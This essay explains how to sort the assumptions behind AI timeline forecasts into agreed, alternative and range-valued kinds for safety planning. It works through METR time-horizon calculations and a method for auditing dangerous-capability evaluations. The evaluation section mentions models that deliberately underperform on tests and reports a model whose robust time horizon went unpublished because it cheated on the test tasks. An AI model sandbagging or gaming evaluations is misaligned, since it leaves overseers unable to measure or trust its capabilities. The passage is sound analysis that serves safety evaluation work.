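# Sorting the assumptions behind AI forecasts into agreed, alternative and range-valued ones for safety planning

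## What AI forecasts assume and the three kinds of assumption

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how fast they will improve before then. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, models of growth in computing power and extrapolations of measured trends, and they can differ by decades. Governments, AI companies and research funders use them to decide which safety measures to prepare, and by when. In this field, *timelines* are estimates of when a type of AI will arrive, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

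An estimate of this sort depends on assumptions that forecasters often leave unstated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. A planner who writes "2047" into a schedule has picked one definition over the other, perhaps without noticing. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

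Planners can treat some of these assumptions as true in every scenario, build separate scenarios around others, and give the rest a range of values. This sorting combines distinctions that oil-company planners, management consultants, policy analysts and military planners drew between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, but it is not a standard scheme.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A scenario describes what could happen in enough detail for a reader to think through the consequences. In *Defining Uncertainty*, a paper on uncertainty in policy models, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) say that a scenario should rest on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions about the main driving forces. A plan is a commitment to act that specifies who will do what, by when and with what money.

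Suppose a government reads a forecast that puts the median arrival of AGI at 2035, and schedules a new inspection regime for AI laboratories to start in 2034. The same forecast may include a 30 percent chance of arrival before 2032. If AGI arrives in 2031, the plan fails even though the forecast was not wrong. The plan also fails if AGI arrives in 2035 but one company reaches it through a few months of sudden progress between two yearly inspections. The forecaster assumed smooth growth to draw the curve, and the government adopted that assumption along with the date without writing it down.

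Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, a retrospective on planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today. This is often true, but their forecasts fail when a large shift occurs, which is when planners need them most. According to a review he cited, the best-known American economic forecasters had done well for more than half of the period since 1970 but had made four large errors. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast for the next year was 2.1 percent growth, but the US economy shrank by 1.8 percent. This record is good evidence that trend forecasts fail at turning points, though it doesn't show whether any other method would have predicted them.

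Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics, and that a forecast can give structure to scenarios even when nobody trusts its central date. They compare AGI with military contingencies such as a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first settling how likely it is. To prepare in this way, planners use a *scenario set*, a small group of contrasting, internally consistent futures, and test their plans against the whole group.

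### Agreed, alternative and range-valued assumptions

An *agreed assumption* is a statement about AI development that planners treat as true in every scenario in a set. One example is "AI systems in 2030 will be more capable than today's." Planners can agree to use this assumption without proving it, and it could turn out false, for example after a war or a worldwide ban.

An *alternative assumption* is one of a few distinct possibilities, each of which needs its own scenario because it changes which plan works. For example, researchers dispute whether AI research will become self-accelerating, with AI systems doing so much of it that each generation speeds up work on the next. The answer affects the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A parliament could see the first alarming systems, hold hearings and pass a law during a takeoff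 of several years, but probably not during one of several months. Waiting to legislate until the danger is visible is therefore a *single-view plan*, one that works only if a particular alternative, or a particular part of a range, proves true.

A *range-valued assumption* is a quantity, such as a date or a growth rate, that planners give as a span of values, with or without probabilities. The example here is the growth of the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. One could assume that it doubles every three to seven months, roughly the span of the estimates published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If a system has a time horizon of eight hours today and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the time horizon is

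8 × 2^(t/d) hours.

After two years, a doubling time of seven months gives about 86 hours, or about two working weeks, while a doubling time of three months gives 2,048 hours, or about a working year. A developer deciding how much unsupervised work to permit would want different plans for the two cases. After only three months, however, the same doubling times give 11 and 16 hours, and the difference would affect few decisions. So whether a quantity can be left as a range depends on the plan and on how far ahead it extends.

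Splitting every assumption into alternatives produces too many scenarios to manage, though it would be safer in principle. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield that has a handful of variables about AI development, each with three to six values, which combine into 486 scenarios. A study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables yields 15,116,544. Each assumption that planners can agree on, or leave as a range inside a scenario, removes one factor from that multiplication.

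Convergence Analysis also comes closest, among writers on AI, to the threefold sorting itself. It notes that a variable may be discrete, like the technical approach that leads to transformative AI, or continuous, like the time until it arrives, and that variables may be "more or less fixed". Fixed here means hard for anyone to change, so a fixed variable is not necessarily an agreed assumption. People can disagree entirely about the relationship between general intelligence and agency, which Convergence Analysis gives as an example of a rigid feature of the world.

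The sorting responds to what policy analysts call *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count such uncertainties among the most important and the hardest to handle. In a well-documented case involving AI, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, estimated existential risks and had incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate, the two groups still had not converged on the risk of human extinction from AI. Averaging their estimates would give a probability that neither group believes.

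### Predetermined elements at Shell

The idea that planners should first look for what is already settled comes from Wack, who ran Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. His first attempt at scenarios, at Shell's French company, instead started from two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. He combined them into four scenarios, which led to simplistic and conflicting strategies. According to Wack, the exercise was still useful in an unexpected way, because the planners learned from studying how the uncertainties affected each other that some things were already settled.

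He called these *predetermined elements*, events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can foretell a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. Wack wanted planners to give as much attention to *critical uncertainties*, the remaining factors that matter greatly to the outcome but are highly uncertain.

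Shell's planners used the arithmetic of oil reserves to work out, country by country, what was already largely determined. Iran's reserves would shrink relative to its production in every scenario, so Iran would eventually stop expanding output and start raising prices. Saudi Arabia, in all but a low-growth world, would earn more from oil than its government could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies expected to need from it by 1985. In 1972 the planners still presented two families of scenarios, one with a supply disruption and one in which supply somehow sufficed. One scenario in the second family needed what they called three miracles at once. By 1973 they had dropped that family and put the disruption into their baseline.

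The oil shock involved all three kinds of assumption. The planners agreed that it would happen. Its date and the size of the price rise could each fall within a wide range; the planners expected the disruption at a price renegotiation in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. The response had distinct alternatives, which the 1972 scenarios treated separately: a solution through private enterprise, a solution through government intervention, and no solution.

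Shell also used two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and by 15 years, to measure its *regret* if it was wrong. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given scenario than the best plan for that scenario. For example, a company that stops building refineries because it expects a shock will do worse than if it had kept building, for as long as the boom continues.

Wack's account calls for some caution, because he was describing his own success a dozen years later. He admits that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on the scenarios. The search for predetermined elements did not become routine elsewhere either, and Burt and Wright found in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that the idea had received little attention. Being predetermined is also a stricter test than being agreed. Data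 centres already under construction are predetermined, like the flood that follows rain on the upper Ganges. The assumption that there will be more capable systems in 2030 is less certain, because it depends both on those data centres and on a judgement that nobody will stop using them to train better systems.

### Discrete futures, ranges and ambiguity

*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) is the closest match to the threefold sorting. The three McKinsey consultants complained that managers treated the future as either predictable or impossible to predict. They start with research, because planners can find out many of the things they do not know. Only what remains unknown after the best possible analysis counts as *residual uncertainty*. The same step applies to AI. For example, governments mostly do not know how much of its own research an AI company has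 automated, but the company could measure this and tell them.

Residual uncertainty falls into four levels. At level 1, a clear-enough future, a single forecast is precise enough to settle the strategy. For example, an airline facing a low-cost rival at its hub can learn enough about customers, costs and capacity that the remaining doubt would not change its decision. Whether a future is clear enough therefore depends on the decision, and agreed assumptions should be judged the same way. The assumption that AI will be "more capable than today's" is very vague as a forecast, but it is enough for deciding whether to keep a safety team.

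Level 2, alternate futures, covers a few discrete outcomes. In late 1995, American long-distance telephone companies were waiting for Congress to deregulate local service. No analysis could predict whether the bill would pass, and the right time to invest in networks depended on the answer. Level 3 is a range of futures. A European consumer-goods company considering entering India may learn from the best market research only that between 10 and 30 percent of customers will buy, with no natural scenarios in between. At level 4, true ambiguity, planners cannot identify the range of outcomes, and perhaps not even the variables. Companies considering Russia in 1992 could not outline the property laws they would operate under.

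The threefold sorting has no place for level 4, and this gap matters more than the 1997 article suggests. Courtney and colleagues called level 4 rare and transitory, and placed at least half of all strategy problems in levels 2 and 3 and most of the rest at level 1. In *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview after the financial crisis, Courtney said that most important decisions are at levels 3 and 4. Both claims are consultants' impressions rather than counts. Still, someone who believes that nobody can bound the consequences of a fast takeoff holds a level 4 view, and planners can represent that view only by marking where their scenarios stop.

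Walker and colleagues drew a longer scale for people who build policy models. It runs from determinism, the unattainable case of knowing everything, through statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance to total ignorance, where people do not know what they do not know. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie rank a range as more uncertain than a few discrete outcomes because they classify uncertainty by the shape of the possible outcomes. Walker and colleagues classify it by whether anyone can attach probabilities to the outcomes, so they rank discrete possibilities without probabilities as more uncertain than a continuum with probabilities. According to *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog summary, Walker later adopted a four-level scale much like Courtney's but kept probability as a dividing line, with deep uncertainty starting at level 3.

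A range-valued assumption can express either statistical or scenario uncertainty. "Three to seven months, with a median of four" expresses statistical uncertainty, whereas "three to seven months" alone is closer to scenario uncertainty. A planner who treats the midpoint of the second range as the most likely value is adding information that the assumption doesn't contain.

The same paper separates the level of uncertainty from its *location* in a model. A doubling time is a parameter, while the claim that growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, is part of the model's structure. Walker and colleagues warn that focusing only on statistical uncertainty takes that structure for granted. If AI research becomes self-accelerating, for example, the doubling time shrinks as systems improve, and no fixed value between three and seven months describes the result. The range is valid only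 under the alternative in which the doubling time stays constant, so planners have to separate the alternatives first and then state a range within each.

Walker and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which research may reduce, from uncertainty due to the thing's own variability, which research may not reduce. Research can also reveal complications that leave people less certain. For planners who cannot wait, they borrow a contrast between two journeys. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance, while Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored American West, knew there would be forks in the road but not where. A journey like theirs calls for plans that are easy to change or plans that succeed in many situations. Plans of the second kind include *robust actions*, which do acceptably well in every scenario in the set.

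### Assumption-Based Planning

The methods so far begin with the future, whereas planners using Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around 1990, begin with an existing plan and ask what would break it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as any claim about the future on which an organisation's work or plans rest, and they deliberately leave its truth out of the definition. They class "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, though it sounds like a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement.

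The method keeps only assumptions whose failure would force a major change in the plan. The 1993 report calls these assumptions important, and Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls them *load-bearing*. The Army expected to fight alongside other nations, but that assumption was not load-bearing because its doctrine would have stayed the same had it fought alone. The assumption "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" was load-bearing. An assumption is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. Dewar and colleagues call this period the planning time horizon, which is unrelated to the time horizon that measures AI task length.

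The search found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 stated and eight unstated. Among the nine examples printed in the report, the researchers judged only the unstated ones to be arguably load-bearing. This is a single case, and the same people found and graded the assumptions, but it gives planners a reason to look beyond the caveats a forecast lists. To find events that might break the assumptions, RAND then asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing the Army's role. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and consequential. For example, one question was whether the United Nations had acquired enough military force to enforce sanctions.

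Planners identify three things for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement that shows the assumption failing or an alternative coming true. A *shaping action* is an attempt to prevent the failure, or to cause it if the organisation would welcome it. A *hedging action* prepares the organisation for a failure it may be unable to prevent. Suppose an AI company's safety plan has human staff review all research code written by AI systems. The load-bearing assumption is that reviewers can keep pace. A growing backlog would be a signpost, capping the volume of AI-written code would be a shaping action, and starting work on automated review before anyone needs it would be a hedging action. Sarma and colleagues propose a signpost for a whole family of scenarios. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines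 if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Wack looked for certainties to build on, whereas Dewar and colleagues at RAND regard judgements that have hardened into "facts" as the most likely source of serious disruption. They point out that in their own field, the disappearance of the threat to Europe once looked so improbable that a planner shortening a list of risks would have removed it. Both attitudes are useful for agreed assumptions. Planners can use Wack's standard to require evidence of causes already at work before they agree on an assumption, and the RAND method gives them reason to keep a signpost on it afterwards.

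### Where the schemes disagree

The table lists the nearest equivalents. Several are loose, and two of the schemes have no separate category for ranges.

| Threefold sorting | Wack | Courtney and colleagues | Walker and colleagues | Dewar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Predetermined elements | Level 1, clear-enough future | Close to determinism | Assumptions that no plausible event would break within the planning period |
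| Alternative | Critical uncertainties | Level 2, alternate futures | Scenario uncertainty | An imagined world in which a load-bearing assumption has failed |
| Range-valued | None | Level 3, range of futures | Statistical uncertainty, where probabilities exist | None |
| No place | None | Level 4, true ambiguity | Recognised and total ignorance | None |

Range-valued assumptions are the most contested of the three kinds. Wack dismissed scenarios that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because Shell's managers could not use them. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie accept a range as an honest description, but advise turning it into four or five scenarios. The case for leaving an assumption as a range applies to a narrower situation than either discusses. If the same plan is best at both ends, dividing the range into scenarios adds work without changing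 any decision.

The two schemes also use different tests. The consultants sort by the shape of the outcomes, and they say the strategy would change if managers knew the outcome, whether the possibilities are discrete or continuous. The company entering India would be much more aggressive at 30 percent than at 10. In the threefold sorting, a range becomes a set of alternatives when the plan would change within it, so if the company's choice changes at some point in the range, the planner should split the range there. The consultants also assign a level to a whole strategic situation, whereas a single AI safety plan usually rests on assumptions of every kind, so planners have to sort them one by one.

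The schemes also differ over probabilities. At level 2, Courtney and colleagues give high priority to learning how likely each outcome is. Walker and colleagues say that nobody can formulate those probabilities under scenario uncertainty. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on what could happen rather than what will, but they use a rough product of importance and probability when a list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long. Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would succeed in every scenario, but most succeed in some and fail in others, so someone has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

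## Breaking a forecast into its assumptions

Dewar and colleagues searched plans for assumptions whose failure could make the plans fail, and planners can search a forecast in much the same way. They first define the event being forecast. Then they write down the model used to estimate its date, separate the model's structure from its parameters, look for assumptions the forecaster left unstated, and mark every assumption their own plan depends on.

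Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that follows METR's measurements, gives a typical headline forecast that AI systems will complete month-long tasks by mid-2027 if the current rate continues. The date comes from a one-line formula, so planners can calculate how much changing each assumption would shift it.

### Fixing the event

Forecasters who disagree about a date are often predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation starts when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

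The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. Which stage matters depends on the plan. A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely deployed, so security measures have to be ready when it first exists, while retraining programmes can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear.

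Language models drafted the RAND report, so readers should check its definitions against the surveys it cites. The report defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Anyone who uses the survey median of 2047 should take the definition from the survey itself.

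The term "month-long" in the Metavert forecast needs the same care. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone, and the systems usually finish several times faster than people do. In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours.

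The event is then a public AI model reaching a 50 percent time horizon of 167 hours on tasks like METR's. Metavert reports that in the spring of 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models but thought companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. A planner concerned with when a capability first exists should therefore expect an earlier date than the public record shows.

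### Writing down the model

If the time horizon is *h* hours today and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a target of *H* hours after

T = d × log₂(H ÷ h) days.

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4. The dates below illustrate the method, using the model's release date as the starting point.

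| Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date | Time to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 | 657 days | November 2027 |
| Four months (122 days) | 463 days | May 2027 | 900 days | July 2028 |
| 196.5 days | 746 days | February 2028 | 1,450 days | January 2030 |

The middle row reproduces Metavert's "mid-2027". The other two rows use doubling times that METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of test tasks. METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

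The 89-day doubling time predates a correction that METR (2026) explained in March. METR's curve-fitting had included a penalty term that inflated the time horizons of strong models, and removing it cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, and the trend since 2024 covers roughly six doublings, so by rough arithmetic the correction would lengthen the 89 days by only a few days. The estimate for the period since 2023 barely moved. It was about 129 days in the METR data that Metavert read in October, though METR had added newer models by then.

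The same formula gave a much later date when it was applied a year earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric and found a doubling time of about seven months. METR's extrapolation of that trend reached 167 hours in 2030. The bottom row of the table has nearly the same doubling time but reaches 167 hours in February 2028, because time horizons grew faster than the seven-month trend in the meantime and the calculation now starts from a longer time horizon.

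### Parameters

An error in the doubling time scales the whole forecast time to reach a target, so it matters more for distant targets. Raising the doubling time from 89 to 196.5 days delays the working month by about 13 months and the working year by about 26. An error in the starting point shifts every target's date by the same amount. If the true horizon is half the measured one, each date slips by one doubling time.

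The starting point is very uncertain. Metavert gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, the target would be about 20 months away at the low end of that interval and about six months away at the high end. When METR left out the publicly available test tasks, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would delay the date by about three months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

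Starting from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also makes the forecast date earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month, had a horizon of about 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4, released a month later, had one of about 5.7 hours. If Claude Opus 4.6's score was partly luck, a trend line through all the frontier models would be a safer starting point.

The target lies far outside the data as well. No task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five have human completion times measured by METR, and the rest have estimated lengths. METR now marks any measurement on that suite above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated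 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. A planner making a real forecast should start from that update.

### Structure

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. The evidence for this comes from METR, which compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also saw no sign of a slowdown. This is decent evidence about the past, but METR's published doubling times range from 196.5 days down to 89, even though they come from largely the same data with different starting years. They would be close together if one exponential described the whole period.

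METR found that the choice of tasks explains part of the faster recent trend. If the rest is a real change around 2024, a planner who uses a doubling time of 196.5 days as the slow end of a range is assuming that growth will return to its earlier rate, and one who uses 89 days is assuming that the recent rate will last. Both are structural assumptions, even though they look like parameter values.

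The doubling time could also keep changing. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* days and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

With a first doubling of four months, the constant trend reaches 167 hours in about 15 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it takes about 13 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, about 17. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 30 months on the constant trend, 22 with shortening doublings and 41 with lengthening ones. The choice between these trends therefore makes little difference to a plan for 2027 but a large difference to one for 2029. With doublings that shorten by 10 percent, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, so nobody should use it that far out.

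METR thinks there is a good argument for eventual growth of this kind, since an AGI would have no limit on the length of task it could do. But there is little data on how quickly the doubling times would shorten. In a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, changing the parameter for this rate can shift the arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

The most direct evidence comes from inside a developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of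 AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, an 89-day doubling time would fall to about 45 days, outside any range based on METR's published trends. That assumption is very uncertain, because the assessment relied on an index of easily checked tasks, which METR warned might exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

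Sarma and colleagues group disagreements about AGI into three *cruxes*, points on which changing one's mind would change the conclusion. The capability crux is whether scaling up current approaches is enough or their architecture imposes a limit, and therefore whether the time horizon ever reaches 167 hours. The takeoff crux is how fast capabilities grow, and therefore whether the doubling time shrinks. To illustrate its importance, they cite a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, in which AI systems gradually replace human researchers. The assumed speed of automation in that model largely determines whether the transition is gradual or abrupt.

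The Metavert forecast is about a test result, so it does not depend on the diffusion crux, the question of how quickly AI transforms the economy. A forecast of job losses would depend mostly on that crux. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about when a labour ministry needs to act.

### What the forecast leaves unsaid

Metavert's headline does not mention a success rate, but the date assumes 50 percent. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the curve gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

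horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. A working month is 7.2 doublings from the 80 percent horizon, compared with 3.8 from the 50 percent horizon, so with a four-month doubling time the date moves from May 2027 to June 2028. Since METR finds similar trends at the two success rates, the delay should be about 13 months for other targets too.

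Planners should choose the success rate that suits their plan, since neither rate is more correct. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and that it would need a much larger set of tasks to measure 99 percent horizons. But someone misusing a model may be able to try repeatedly and need only one success. Planners cannot choose a rate if they don't know that the forecast assumes one.

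The forecast also doesn't address how performance on test tasks carries over to real work. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded, whereas most month-long projects involve other people. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. According to Newsroom America, models in the November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

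Company data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A success rate below half on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 percent horizon of no more than a few hours, even though Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier.

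The date depends on whether this gap is stable. If real-work horizons are always, say, an eighth of test horizons, real work lags by three doublings, or one year at four months each. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times lower. This supports a constant lag, though a long one of five to seven doublings.

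Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He notes that at an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's published success rates still show fast growth. In March its agents succeeded at 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October their success rate was higher than that on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. This rules out stagnation but doesn't show whether real work is keeping pace with a four-month trend. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

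The one-line formula has no term for interruptions to development, so its last unstated assumption is that none will occur. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling, and that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could each end this.

### Assumptions inside capability evaluations

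METR's measurements are also used for safety decisions, where a hidden assumption can do more damage than a wrong date. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines how developers use evaluations to argue that a model is safe. Evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design simpler *proxy tasks* that test for the necessary abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability.

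That inference needs three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. It must be impossible for a model to succeed at the dangerous task without succeeding at the proxy. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which they may fail to do if they lack the right technique or if the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because experts can anticipate what malicious people would try and can test versions of the model without its safety training. They see no clear way to justify the last two for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no human would consider.

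Claims about future models need more assumptions. Developers look for *precursor* abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. This plan assumes that the dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursor, that evaluators track everything that improves models, and that their forecasts are accurate. It also assumes that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is long enough for a test to fall within it. This last assumption is demanding. Under the time-horizon formula, if a developer tests every six months, the horizon grows between tests by a factor of 2.8 at a four-month doubling time, and by a factor of about four at 89 days. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the size of the gap, or even whether there will be one.

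Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They would have development stop if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. The disclosure requirement is hard to object to, since the proposal makes an exception for details that could give people ideas for attacks. The stopping rule is severe, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied it strictly would halt work on high-risk systems. Whether that counts for or against the rule depends on how much weight one gives to imperfect evidence. Barnett and Thiergart would still run the evaluations for information, but would not accept them as proof of safety.

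Outside evaluators have since become more explicit. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, naming the two claims it tried to assess, both about whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR reported that it had ten business days of access through the model's programming interface and did not assess the model's alignment or its compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text. This comes close to the declaration half of the proposal, though METR and Anthropic did it voluntarily.

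Justifying assumptions has advanced less than declaring them. For the November assessment, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, unreleased results and staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. *Declare and Justify* focuses mainly on the risk that tests make models look too weak, and hardly considers that models can also look too strong by cheating. METR published no robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of such cheating.

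### Marking what the plan depends on

Planners can sort the assumptions once they are written down. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from a base case. The base case starts at 12 hours with 50 percent success and a constant four-month doubling time, and reaches 167 hours in May 2027.

| Input | Kind | Date if the input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 89 to 196.5 days | Range-valued | January 2027 to February 2028 |
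| Starting horizon of 60.6 to 5.3 hours | Range-valued | August 2026 to October 2027 |
| Doubling time stays constant | Alternative | March 2027 if each doubling is 10 percent shorter, July 2027 if 10 percent longer |
| Success rate of 50 percent | Choice | June 2028 at 80 percent |
| Test tasks represent real work | Hidden assumption | Four months later for each factor of two between them |

Once someone has stated the hidden assumption, it needs sorting again. If the lag between tests and real work is constant, its length is a range-valued assumption. Whether the lag is constant or growing is an alternative assumption, because a growing lag could postpone the event indefinitely.

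Which of these assumptions are load-bearing depends on the plan. Suppose a developer aims to have automated monitoring ready by May 2027, before its agents can carry out month-long projects. The doubling time is load-bearing because a doubling time shorter than four months would make the monitoring late, so the planner should split the range at four months. If real work lags behind the tests, the monitoring will be ready early, so the step to real work isn't load-bearing. But if the developer also counts on those agents to do much of its safety research from mid-2027, both the success rate and the step to real work become load-bearing. That research will arrive a year or more late if the agents turn out to be less reliable or less useful than expected from the tests.

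## Assumptions that every scenario can share

Once planners have written down a forecast's assumptions, they can look for those that don't need to vary between scenarios. For example, the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 all share a minimum level of capability, and Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on five stated assumptions. Each agreed assumption keeps the scenario set small, but if it is false, every scenario is flawed and nobody will have tested the plan for that case.

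### Four tests

Planners can call an assumption agreed if people who otherwise disagree accept it, independent kinds of evidence support it, it holds over the whole planning period, and planners would notice its failure in time to change course. These four tests draw on Wack and on Assumption-Based Planning, but they are not an established checklist.

The assumption "AI systems in 2030 will be more capable than today's" does well on all four criteria. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects decades of slow progress can both accept it. The evidence includes test results, data centres under construction and money companies have already committed. If progress stopped a year from now, the models released in the meantime would still make it true. A long period without better models would be easy to notice.

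Whether people accept an assumption and whether evidence supports it need separate tests, because experts can agree and be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Agreement is still useful to a planner, since people who reject an assumption will ignore every scenario built on it. But it mainly shows who will use the scenarios, so planners need the other tests to judge whether the assumption is likely to be true.

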